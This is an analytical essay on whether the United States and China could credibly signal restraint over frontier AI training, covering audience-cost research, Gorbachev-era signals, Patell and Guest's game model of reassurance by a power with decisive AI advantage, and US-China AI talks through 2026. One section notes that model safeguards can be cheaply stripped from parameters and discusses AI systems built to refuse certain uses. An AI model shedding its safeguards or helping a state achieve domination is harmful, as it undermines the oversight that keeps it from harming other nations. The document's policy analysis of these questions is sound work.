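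The advantage of reducible costs may be smaller than it looks. Ratings ranged from 3.11 to 4.45 across the four "no cost" groups, so the wording alone changed opinions by more than most of the costs did. Reducible costs had the lowest "no cost" rating and matched tying hands at the high level. Comparing ratings within a row is therefore safer than comparing them between rows.

Experienced politicians seem to react much as the public does. In *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018) report a survey experiment in which both tied hands and sunk costs affected how resolved members of the Israeli parliament judged a leader to be. However, people may behave differently when they have something at stake. In Quek's earlier experiments, players in games with real incentives were more likely to sink costs if they had more resolve, but their opponents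 gave way just as often without the signal as with it.

All these studies concern threats, and a promise of restraint requires a different inference. Patell and Guest cite two studies that address assurances. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) finds that a reputation for restraint makes a state's assurances more credible. Takei (2025) concludes from a survey experiment on East Asia that audience costs can also make assurances credible. Neither study deals with a promise that a state might gain lasting dominance by breaking, which is the hard case for AI.

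### Do audience costs matter outside surveys?

A public promise constrains a leader only if voters or foreign governments are willing to punish a breach. *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz, 2007) provided the first direct evidence that voters are. Its survey experiments showed that leaders lose public support when they threaten a foreign country and then back down, and that this happens under a wide range of conditions.

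A leader may face a political penalty that is too small to affect a decision. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, objected that Tomz did not compare the political penalty for backing down with the penalty for going to war. They ran two large survey experiments on representative samples and measured approval of the president after every outcome of a crisis, including war. The equivalent comparison for a training limit would be between anger at a broken promise and the popularity of winning the AI race. Voters who thought their country had gained from the breach might not be angry at all.

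Historians have found less evidence of audience costs than survey researchers have. Marc Trachtenberg (2012) studied a dozen crises between great powers and found "little evidence" that audience costs had played a crucial part in any of them. He had trouble finding any case in which they played much of a part. Similarly, *Do States Really Sink Costs to Signal Resolve?* (2024) reviewed the mainstream literature's examples of sunk-cost signals and found almost no clear-cut cases.

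Part of the explanation may be that real signals mix several kinds of cost. Mobilising an army is expensive, attracts public attention and improves the odds of winning, so a historian cannot easily isolate one effect. Experiments can, but only in an artificial setting. Together, the studies indicate that observers pay attention to costs, but nobody has shown that public promises alone restrain a great power when the stakes are high.

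The theory was developed around elected leaders, so it is unclear whether China's government can tie its hands. Quek cites several studies suggesting that audience costs also exist under authoritarian rule. But the audience would have to care about the promise, and in either country, a public that has heard little about training limits is unlikely to punish its government for exceeding one.

### Gorbachev's test moratorium and troop cuts

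Two Soviet offers from the end of the Cold War show how much an offer's credibility depends on the kind of sacrifice it involves. In the summer of 1985 the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced that his country would stop testing nuclear weapons on 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. He invited the United States to do the same and extended the moratorium several times. The Reagan administration treated it largely as propaganda and carried out more than twenty tests before the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987.

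On 7 December 1988 Gorbachev told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 people, about a tenth of the total, within two years. It would withdraw 50,000 troops and 5,000 tanks from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, along with units trained for assault landings and river crossings. He did not make the cuts conditional on any Western reduction.

Andrew Kydd's *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) applies costly signalling to reassurance and treats the end of the Cold War as one of its main cases. In Kydd's account, a gesture builds trust when an untrustworthy state would hesitate to make it. The Soviet moratorium on nuclear testing was a poor signal by this standard. A hostile Soviet Union could have stopped testing for a while, especially as American officials believed it had just finished a series of tests, and it could have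 started again whenever it liked. If the Americans had joined in, the moratorium would have slowed their weapons programme while doing little harm to the Soviet one.

Gorbachev's troop cuts would have been a much greater sacrifice for a government that planned to attack Western Europe. Such a government would have needed the forward tank divisions and river-crossing equipment, while one that only wanted to defend itself could manage without them. The cuts would also have taken a long time to reverse, and NATO would have seen the tanks returning.

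The Soviet moratorium on nuclear testing had some value as a signal. The Soviet Union went without tests for 18 months while the United States continued, and in 1986 it let American scientists install seismic instruments near its main test site in Kazakhstan. The longer the pause lasted, the harder it became to dismiss as a stunt. But the instruments could only help to show that the Soviet Union was not testing at the time, and they provided little evidence about what it would do next.

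The troop cuts explain only part of the change in Western opinion. By the time of the speech, Gorbachev had signed the 1987 treaty abolishing intermediate-range missiles, under which the Soviet Union destroyed more missiles than the United States and admitted inspectors. He had also begun to withdraw from Afghanistan. He therefore had a record when he made the 1988 offer, whereas he had been in office for only a few months at the time of the moratorium. Because the record preceded the offer, its effect on Western opinion cannot be separated from that of the troop cuts.

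The Soviet troop cuts left some American officials unconvinced. Brent Scowcroft, President Bush's national security adviser, said in January 1989 that the Cold War was not over, and the new administration spent months reviewing its policy. A sceptic could argue that the Soviet economy could no longer support such a large army, so the cuts saved money and were not a sacrifice. A Chinese offer to train smaller models would face the same objection, because China is short of chips.

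A voluntary pause in AI training resembles the moratorium because the chips remain in place and the developer can resume within days. Dismantling large clusters or moving them abroad would be closer to withdrawing tanks. The parallel is imperfect because tank divisions had few civilian uses, while AI chips also run everyday services, so even a country committed to restraint would need them.

### Restraint by a country with overwhelming power

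Patell and Guest study the hardest case for reassurance, in which the United States is about to obtain AI so powerful that it could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", the ability to get its way in every sphere of power indefinitely. Adversaries might then start a preventive war because they fear "trampling", the paper's term for the United States destroying their sovereignty. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince adversaries that it would leave them alone, and argue that doing so would be in its own interest, since even a war it won would be very damaging.

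Two problems make offers of restraint harder to believe than ordinary signals. The power-shift problem is that a penalty that matters today may be trivial to a country with overwhelming power. A fine of many billions would mean little to a country that AI had made vastly richer, and foreign anger would matter little if it no longer needed anyone's cooperation. The type-shift problem is that intentions change. A new president may be more aggressive than the one who made the promise, and even the same president may find dominance more attractive once it is within reach. The Soviet Union nearly had such a change of leadership in August 1991, when hardliners briefly detained Gorbachev and tried to take over the government.

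The paper's appendices model this as a game between the United States, which is either restrained or aggressive, and a rival that cannot tell which. The United States first chooses a signal, and the rival then decides whether to start a preventive war. If it does not, the United States obtains its advantage and decides whether to exploit it. As an illustration, suppose war gives each side a payoff of −20 and continued peace gives each side 0. If the United States exploits its advantage, the rival receives −100, while the United States receives 50 if it is aggressive and 0 if it is restrained.

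Sunk costs cannot make an offer of restraint believable in this game. If the rival attacks whenever it sees no signal, a restrained United States will accept a cost of up to 20 to avoid war. An aggressive one will accept up to 70, because it avoids war and can also dominate the rival. Any sunk cost large enough to deter the aggressive type would therefore also deter the restrained one. Instalment costs fail for the same reason.

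Tying hands works if the penalty for breaking the promise is at least 50. Both types then make the promise and keep it, so the rival can safely hold back without learning which type it faces. Reducible costs work the same way, with a deposit of at least 50 in place of the penalty. Patell and Guest consider reducible costs among the more promising options, because a material loss does not depend on voters or foreign governments choosing to punish a breach. But the power-shift problem makes it hard to find a valuable enough deposit.

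A tied-hands signal can separate the two types only under unusual conditions. The aggressive type must think that leaving its advantage unused would be at least as bad as a war, perhaps because the rival might catch up, and the penalty for breaking the promise must be at least 70. The aggressive United States then declines to promise anything, and the rival attacks it. Learning which type it faces would help the rival but would not keep the peace, which is a good reason to prefer an arrangement that restrains both types.

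Even a sufficient penalty can fail to make an offer of restraint believable if the state making it might later turn aggressive. In the appendix on type shifts, the rival holds back only if the chance that a restrained United States will turn aggressive is no greater than the cost of war divided by the cost of being trampled, which here is 20/100, or 20 per cent. If the rival thought there was a 25 per cent chance that the next president would exploit the advantage regardless, it would attack now, even though the current president was sincere and had sent the right signal.

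### Removing the option to break a promise

Because penalties may be too small, Patell and Guest also consider foreclosure guarantees, which would make trampling difficult or impossible. One version would keep dangerous abilities, such as designing revolutionary weapons, out of AI systems. Another would leave the abilities in place but make the systems refuse to use them against other countries, no matter who gave the order.

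Both versions face serious technical problems. Developers cannot yet make AI systems refuse reliably, and anyone with access to a model's parameters can cheaply remove its safeguards. An adversary would have to check the known systems and become confident that there were no secret ones. A harmless-looking system might help to invent technologies that the military could then use without it, or help to build a successor without the same guarantee. Patell and Guest suggest that each system could refuse to work on any successor that lacked the guarantee, but this would make an AI's goals hard to change later, even if they turned out to be mistaken.

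More ordinary measures might provide partial reassurance if a government combined several of them:

- Developers could write respect for national sovereignty into the documents that define how their models should behave.
- The president could appoint officials with a record of restraint.
- The Defense Department could give Congress fuller reports on secret weapons programmes that draw on AI.
- Congress could demand a greater say before any first strike.

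Depending on their wording, such laws might not cover an AI-enabled first strike. One earlier bill on war powers defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involves members of the armed forces and lasts, or is expected by the president to last, more than a week. An AI-enabled first strike might involve no soldiers and be over in a day. A new rule on AI weapons could also alarm adversaries by suggesting that the United States expects to have such weapons soon.

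Patell and Guest also discuss mechanisms they regard as highly speculative. "Active shields" would be weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. They would reassure an adversary only if they made up most of the American arsenal and neither side could fool their sensors. "Automatic degradation" would disable important American assets if an American first strike were detected, for example by cutting the power to military data centres. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept such constraints today.

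### Why uncertainty can help

These requirements are severe partly because the game assumes that the United States will certainly obtain overwhelming power. Real adversaries would doubt whether AI can provide such power, whether the United States is on course to get it, and whether an American government would use it to destroy them. Patell and Guest argue that, given these doubts, modest reassurance could be enough to prevent a war.

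In the example, the rival attacks if it sees more than a 20 per cent chance of being trampled. Suppose it thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that AI can confer such an advantage, a 50 per cent chance that the United States would get it, and a 90 per cent chance that the United States would abuse it. The combined risk is 22.5 per cent, so the rival attacks. If American measures reduced the chance of abuse to 75 per cent, the combined risk would fall to 18.75 per cent and the rival would hold back. A rival that was certain AI could confer the advantage and that the United States would get it would hold back only if it put the chance of abuse at 20 per cent or less.

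Reassurance also need not last forever. An adversary that expects to catch up within ten years only needs to believe that the United States will hold back until then. One weakness of this argument is that doubts about American power also make a preventive war less likely, so reassurance is easiest to provide when it is least needed. Reassurance could also fail quickly if a new AI system removed those doubts.

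### What carries over to promises about training

Patell and Guest discuss how a country would use powerful AI after building it, and they explicitly exclude agreements not to build it. Some of the difficulties they describe are smaller for a training limit. A party that starts a forbidden run does not yet have the system the run is meant to produce, so its rivals can respond during the breakout time. They can withdraw from the limit, restrict trade or threaten worse while their threats can still be effective. The power-shift problem therefore depends on how long a breach takes to produce an advantage and how soon the others notice the breach.

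A promise about training also covers more visible activity than a promise about use. A large training run needs thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, whereas a decision to misuse a finished system may leave no trace until it is too late. The main task in checking a training limit would be ruling out secret data centres, which is only one part of checking a foreclosure guarantee. The nearest equivalent to foreclosure would be for a country to have too few chips for a forbidden run, or to keep its chips where others could prevent one.

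The type-shift problem applies almost unchanged to limits on frontier AI. American presidents serve at most two four-year terms, and a limit might have to last for decades. Chinese leaders can stay longer, but outsiders know less about what would make them change course. Physical sacrifices help because they constrain whoever comes next, as the withdrawal of Soviet tanks would have done if the 1991 coup had succeeded.

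The game also lets only one side send signals, while a training limit would require the United States and China to reassure each other. Mutual reassurance could be easier, because each country could make its sacrifice conditional on the other's and take smaller risks at each step. Patell and Guest list this as a question for future research and suggest that an agreement between several countries might allow stronger mechanisms than one country could adopt alone.

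Uncertainty complicates a training limit more than a promise about use. A government that doubts whether AI can bring decisive power has less to fear from a rival's cheating and less to gain by cheating itself, so promises are easier to believe. But doubts about the danger of AI would still shrink the range of deals that both sides would accept.

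## What have Washington and Beijing signalled so far?

The American and Chinese governments have mostly reassured each other about AI in ways that required little sacrifice. Between November 2023 and early December 2026, their leaders agreed to hold talks, endorsed human control over nuclear weapons and promised to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Neither government offered to reduce AI training. Where they have made larger sacrifices, as with American restrictions on chip sales, they have shown a determination to compete.

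### The first talks, 2023–2024

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to start government talks on AI when they met near San Francisco on 15 November 2023. China's state news agency, Xinhua, announced the agreement in *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023), which is two sentences long and includes no agenda or date for the talks.

The delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. American officials said afterwards that they had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese Foreign Ministry said its delegation had objected sternly to American restrictions on China's AI sector, the most important of which were export controls on advanced chips. The two sides issued no joint statement.

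The two sides came to the talks with different purposes. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side and treated the talks as a specialised channel for managing AI risks. China saw them more as a way to steady the whole relationship, much as it had seen earlier talks on climate change, so its complaint about chips was relevant to its purpose. The complaint was also useful evidence of what China wanted, because it had little reason to hide this. China would probably want access to chips in return for accepting a training limit.

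On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting. The promise came with no verification, and keeping it probably required no sacrifice from either country, since neither wanted a machine to start a nuclear war. It is therefore weak evidence that either would give up something it valued. Some Chinese scholars nevertheless treat it as something to build on. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University proposes extending it to other nuclear powers, including Britain, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China.

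### The Beijing summit of May 2026

No official AI talks followed Geneva for more than two years. Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, calls the gap "remarkable", given how fast AI was developing and how many incidents involved frontier systems (*Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, 2026).

President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Anthropic had recently unveiled Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and the Los Angeles Times attributed the new interest in talks to fears of an AI breakthrough. On 19 May Guo Jiakun, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, announced that the two presidents had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. His statement, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), included both promoting AI development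 and improving AI governance. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit opens with a broader agreement to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability".

Agreeing to talk committed neither side to anything, and both had reasons to agree that were unrelated to limiting AI. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026), an analysis by a Washington think tank, finds that Beijing wanted to forestall new American tariffs and export controls. Talks would help, because a government is less likely to impose new restrictions while it is preparing for a meeting. China would have agreed to talk whether it meant to accept limits or only wanted time, so the Americans could learn little from its agreement.

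### The Washington summit of September 2026

Trade negotiators then took over the dialogue. On 30 July, Vice Premier He Lifeng, China's lead on trade with the United States, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent discussed how to carry out the Beijing agreements in a call, according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2026). They also led the first session on AI in September. China's Commerce Ministry counted that session as part of the eighth round of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid and constructive.

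Putting AI in the trade talks makes it easier to exchange a concession on AI for one on chips or tariffs, because the same people negotiate all three. But any trade dispute could then disrupt the AI talks, and finance officials may struggle to negotiate technical limits on training.

Chinese readers had already heard that Washington did not intend to slow down. On 17 September the news site Guancha relayed an Axios report that Bessent was willing to discuss shared risks with China. The article, *美财长贝森特：美方愿与中方讨论人工智能“共同风险”* (2026), reported his offer alongside the Trump administration's rejection of industry calls for slower development and its emphasis on a fierce race with China.

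Trump received Xi in Washington the following week, and each government published its own account of what they had agreed. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both accounts.

| | White House, 25 September | State Council, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its "establishment" |
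| Subject | Risks and benefits | Risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| AI incidents | Agreement to establish a communication channel | Agreement to establish a communication channel |

The texts are so alike that the negotiators must have settled most of the wording together. The American deadline would have allowed a meeting in October, while the Chinese text specified the month. The clearest difference is what they call the technology. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported, but the Chinese text kept "AI". This choice matters little in a dialogue about risks and benefits. A training limit would need much more exact common terms, because parties that defined training or a single run differently could disagree about whether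 one of them had broken the limit.

Neither text mentions limits on development. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). When a reporter asked on 8 October when the dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning referred the question to the responsible department, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*.

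### Ten days in November

In a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November, Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue. He said it should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping human judgement in command. He also confirmed that they would set up a direct channel for serious incidents. But he warned his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the countries.

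Exchanging testing methods would be a more substantial step than another agreement to talk, since each side would have to show the other some of what it knows. But Bessent described it only as an expectation. The speech carried little political risk, because he presented cooperation as happening alongside competition without restricting it.

Three days later, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, met an American delegation and called for more dialogue and cooperation on science, technology and AI. He objected to treating them as security or political issues. His remarks, reported in VOV's *Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI* (2026), fit the pattern of Geneva, because the complaint about security is aimed largely at American technology restrictions.

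On 16 November, three days before the presidents were due to meet, the US Commerce Department tightened those restrictions. The new interim rule increased scrutiny of processor exports to several countries and limited Chinese companies' ability to use AI chips remotely by renting computing power in data centres abroad. According to a Bloomberg report carried by Mint, *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Bessent's Treasury was therefore drafting chip restrictions against China while leading the AI talks with it.

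Beijing could not easily tell whether the rule was meant as pressure before the summit or was a response to a scandal at Nvidia, which had put the Commerce Department's enforcement of the controls under scrutiny. Theories of signalling usually assume that a rival knows whom an act is aimed at, but governments often act for domestic reasons, and foreigners still draw conclusions from what they do.

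On the same day, a reporter asked Mao Ning whether an American agreement with nine other countries on AI supply chains would affect the coming summit. She replied that AI is the common wealth of humanity, that countries should not form closed and exclusive circles in this field, and that the two sides remained in contact about the meeting (Zeng 2026, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*). She did not threaten to cancel the summit.

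Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, around the time of a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. At the summit, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. He called the technology "almost completely good" but added that "we have to watch it", according to VOA. According to Xinhua, Xi told Trump in their bilateral meeting that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and "ensure that AI remains under human control" (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

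The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. In the same interview he said there was "no turning back" and that American labs had to keep "their substantial lead", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang* (2026).

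Trump also told reporters at the White House that day that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), a report by the American broadcaster NPR, describes this as a new move for a president who had insisted that regulation would help China win the race. It adds that nobody had announced what the guardrails would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply.

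Trump might have used "joint guardrails" to mean things already under discussion, such as the incident channel, the exchange of testing methods and the understanding on military AI. He might also have meant new rules, since he told Fox News that both leaders wanted regulation. No public statement links the phrase to a cap on training. American politics may also explain the change of tone. According to NPR, growing technology outages had led Trump to replace the White House's cyber director, and voters from both parties had shown in the midterm elections that they opposed unchecked data-centre construction.

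There is even less public record of the promised November session of the dialogue, and by early December no public account had confirmed that it took place. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese newspaper report, put the date at 27 November and said that the two teams had held several rounds of preparation. The two governments may have postponed the session or met quietly. They may also have counted the Shenzhen summit as the November exchange, since Bessent had said in September that senior officials would continue discussing AI there, according to Phoenix TV's *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026).

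### What does an unwritten promise convey?

No written statement released after the talks mentioned the Shenzhen understanding on military AI, according to VOA. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's account refers to human control in general terms but contains no specific limits on military systems, according to the Czech news article *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* (Centrum.cz). The public therefore knows of the understanding mainly from one American official's television interview.

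Without a text, it is hard to establish what the two sides promised. Bessent described the understanding in two ways. The broad version covers "any military decisions" that AI makes. The narrow version, reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, is that nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved. A general who approved a campaign and then let software choose every target would satisfy the narrow version but break the broad one. According to the Czech article, the American administration has not explained whether a commander would have to confirm each strike.

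This vagueness weakens any audience cost. Americans could criticise Trump for breaking a promise that his own Treasury secretary announced, but his administration could answer that the operation was not a major one. Chinese officials would have an easier defence because they have not publicly confirmed the specific promise. Each government would also find it hard to catch the other in a breach. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, and a weapon that waits for a human decision can look the same from outside as one that does not.

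Such a promise should change a rival's mind only slightly. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the United States is the restrained type and would keep a training limit. Suppose also that there is a 90 per cent chance that a restrained United States would make the Shenzhen promise, and an 80 per cent chance that an opportunistic one would, since making it requires giving up almost nothing. After hearing the promise, Beijing should raise its estimate from 30 per cent to about 33 per cent (0.27 / (0.27 + 0.56)).

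Suppose that Washington had instead put a large share of its AI chips under foreign monitoring, and that a restrained government would do this 60 per cent of the time and an opportunist only 10 per cent. Beijing's estimate of the chance that Washington is restrained would have risen to 72 per cent. These probabilities are invented, but the comparison does not depend much on the exact figures.

The promise does show that the two presidents discussed the subject and that neither was embarrassed to endorse human control. Officials can use that as permission to negotiate a written version. The promise probably also reflects a common interest, because a war started by a software error would hurt both countries. But acting on a shared wish to avoid accidents is much easier than limiting frontier training, which would require each side to give up an advantage it might want.

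### Export controls as leverage

Since October 2022 the United States has required companies to get a government licence before selling advanced AI chips to China, and it has revised these export controls many times. In November 2026 the most powerful chip that Chinese customers could buy under licence was the H200, from Nvidia's second tier.

The controls strengthen the American bargaining position if they slow China down. In the first race example above, a leader with a 70 per cent chance of winning would accept a limit that gave it at least 59 per cent of the benefits. If tighter controls raised its chance of winning to 80 per cent, that minimum would rise to 67 per cent, and the most the follower would concede would rise from 75 to 83 per cent. The controls would therefore improve American terms without making a deal any more likely.

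This leverage works only if China expects Washington to ease the controls in return for concessions such as a training limit. American statements have not made such an exchange seem likely. Bessent said on 20 November that he expected no change in policy on Nvidia's exports. Trump said the same day that he wanted only "older chips" to go to China and would be content if none did.

The leverage may also fade. Trump acknowledged that if American companies did not sell chips to China, "they'll make them themselves". Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders" for the H200, which he attributed to China's efforts to build its own chip industry, though he thought that industry was probably many years behind. By doing without better foreign chips, China accepts a disadvantage now that makes later American threats less effective. This is closer to a signal of resolve than of restraint, although Chinese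 buyers might also have doubted that the supply would last.

### Export controls as a bargaining chip

The two governments have already bargained over some export controls. In September 2025 the United States extended its restrictions to companies at least half-owned by firms on its blacklist. China responded in October with broad controls on rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea later that month, each side suspended its new measures for a year. According to Global Times, negotiators met in September 2026 and discussed extending the arrangement, which the two sides had worked out in Kuala Lumpur.

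The measures in that exchange were only weeks old, and both sides could restore them quickly. The older American controls on AI chips would be harder to trade, because chips that have been sold remain useful after the politics change. If a large sale sufficiently raised China's chance of winning a later race, it could create the commitment problem described earlier, in which a rising follower demands better terms than the leader can accept.

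Rented computing power would be a safer concession than chips, because the owner of a data centre can cut off a customer who breaks the rules, while an exporter cannot take back chips already in China. The restrictions of 16 November curtailed access to rented computing power. In principle, Washington could offer to restore that access in a deal on training, but no American official has publicly proposed this.

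Qian reports that several people in Washington told her stricter export controls would put the United States further ahead and make it more comfortable with slowing down. Dario Amodei, whose essay she quotes, also wants democracies to keep the largest possible lead so that they have room to slow down. Qian is sceptical because she thinks American anxiety depends less on measured gaps than on a general feeling of threat. Even if the gap between models grows, people who fear losing will find evidence of some other Chinese advantage, so the slowdown might never come, however tight the controls become.

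### Export controls as evidence of bad faith

Chinese officials have consistently described technology restrictions as an attempt to hold China back. Xi announced China's Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, the day after the United States tightened its chip controls. The initiative opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development, and the use of technological monopolies and coercive measures to disrupt supply chains. Mao took the same position three years later when warning about closed circles.

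Someone who holds this view has good reason to distrust an American proposal to cap training. If Washington already restricts the chips China can buy, a cap may look like another means to the same end, especially if it preserves the American lead. Jake Sullivan described this suspicion when he said that Beijing sees American proposals for limits as a trap. The argument that controls make Americans comfortable enough to slow down would do little to reassure China either, because the United States would be promising restraint after China has fallen further behind.

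To include this effect in the earlier calculation, suppose there was a 60 per cent chance that a restrained United States would have issued the restrictions of 16 November, perhaps to satisfy Congress, and a 90 per cent chance that an opportunistic one would have. After seeing the restrictions and then hearing the Shenzhen promise, Beijing should put the chance of restraint at about 24 per cent, down from 30 per cent at the start, because the promise would not have fully offset the restrictions.

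Chinese scholars who distrust American motives may still want the talks to continue. A commentary from Fudan University finds no easing of the rivalry over chip controls, frontier models and computing infrastructure, but says both sides still see practical value in communication. Another Tsinghua scholar, cited in AI Safety in China, calls a sweeping framework for cooperation "unrealistic" and prefers narrow subjects on which both countries clearly share the risk. Her examples include exchanges on how to evaluate AI safety and joint exercises based on imagined incidents.

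American officials have tried to answer the accusation. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, said on 1 December that the United States was "not pursuing the strangulation of China". In the same discussion he insisted on a favourable balance of power in the Indo-Pacific, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). The denial addresses the right fear, but the United States gives up nothing by making it, while the chip restrictions remain in force and cost American companies sales.

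Bessent has given a defensive reason for keeping ahead, describing American labs as a shield against dangerous Chinese models already used in cyberattacks. He may be sincere, and a government could want protection without wanting to dominate anyone. But China could use the same reasoning to justify catching up, since it also has to defend itself against foreign models.

### Has China rejected a slowdown?

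Trump's administration has explicitly rejected calls for slower development. China's position is less direct. Guo in May and Wang and Mao in November all called for more cooperation on AI, and none proposed slowing AI development. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for more than 90 per cent uptake of products such as AI devices and software agents by 2030. A government with that target has little interest in a general pause. But the plan concerns the use of AI, so China could in principle pursue it while accepting a cap on the very largest training runs.

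Both governments can endorse Xi's call to keep AI under human control because it does not commit them to accepting or rejecting a limit on training. A supporter of a limit could argue that control requires one, because nobody knows how to control systems far beyond today's. But the call is also consistent with building such systems as fast as possible and testing them carefully.

Neither government's public position may be final, since each has a reason to hide any interest in a limit while bargaining, as described earlier. But the public record would look the same if both truly preferred to race.

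### Sceptics and optimists

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says China still believes it can catch up. If he is right, Beijing has little reason to accept limits that would keep it behind, and it can keep talking while it works to close the gap.

In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, reaches a similar conclusion from the American side. He thinks Trump is freer to approve talks because he is confident in the American lead, but calls a grand bargain or an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Together, Chan's and McGuire's arguments suggest that a large American lead may make Washington willing to talk, but that Beijing would want the gap to close before it accepted any rule that fixed the two countries' positions.

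Kitsch Liao, an associate director at the Atlantic Council's Global China Hub, is more hopeful about military AI. He supports what VOA calls Trump and Xi's understanding, because without clear limits commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. His support is conditional on further work. He told VOA that governments still lack concrete scenarios showing how an AI error could start, escalate or prolong a war, and that they should develop them before such an error does terrible harm.

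Others see value in the incident channel. Christopher LaRoche wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that an AI hotline could be "a step in the right direction", because neither government has a clear way to show that an attack by runaway AI agents was not deliberate. Xiao also argues that practical cooperation can exist alongside competition.

McGuire and Chan doubt that the governments will restrict development, while Liao and LaRoche defend measures that do not require restrictions, so the two camps disagree less than they seem to. Communication about accidents could succeed completely without making a training limit any more likely. It might still help in the long run if officials came to trust one another after handling several incidents honestly, but the talks have not yet produced a record of such cooperation.

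### Before the Miami summit

Trump and Xi may meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit near Miami on 14 and 15 December. In the summer, unnamed sources had already told Patrick (*G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'*, 2026) that the United States had removed much of the substance from the summit's agenda and saw the summit as a setting for the two leaders to meet. Trump later told Fox News that Xi would come, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). On 4 December, however, he told reporters only that China would be represented in some form, according to Realitatea's *Trump spune că Putin a refuzat invitația* (2026).

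The G20 agenda covers lighter economic regulation, energy security and new technologies. That leaves room to discuss AI, but the G20 is not an obvious place to agree restrictions on it. Any definition of "joint guardrails" is more likely to come from the two leaders' own meeting.

Recent military talks suggest that agreeing on details could take much longer than making announcements. American and Chinese defence officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communications, and in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to discuss dangerous encounters at sea. They were also working on a memorandum about preventing accidents. The Korea Times reports that progress was slow because officials in the American administration disagreed. Ships and aircraft are easier to define and observe than training runs, and the two armed forces have discussed them for decades.

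## What do AI companies' offers to slow down show?

While the two governments discussed incidents and testing, American AI companies offered to slow down. In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slower pace of development, and several of his rivals publicly agreed. By December Anthropic had postponed its next large training run, and OpenAI had interrupted training at least twice. None of these offers named a cap on compute, but they matter to any negotiation over a cap because they give some idea of how much delay the companies would tolerate and on what terms.

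### One offer, three audiences

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that companies admit outside evaluators, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on "unchecked" progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Rival companies, the American government and foreign governments could all read the essay, and each had its own reasons to doubt it.

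A company has to judge whether its rivals will really slow down if it does. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with Amodei and promised to admit evaluators too. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right" but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. A competitor that took Musk at his word would expect xAI to keep training at full speed.

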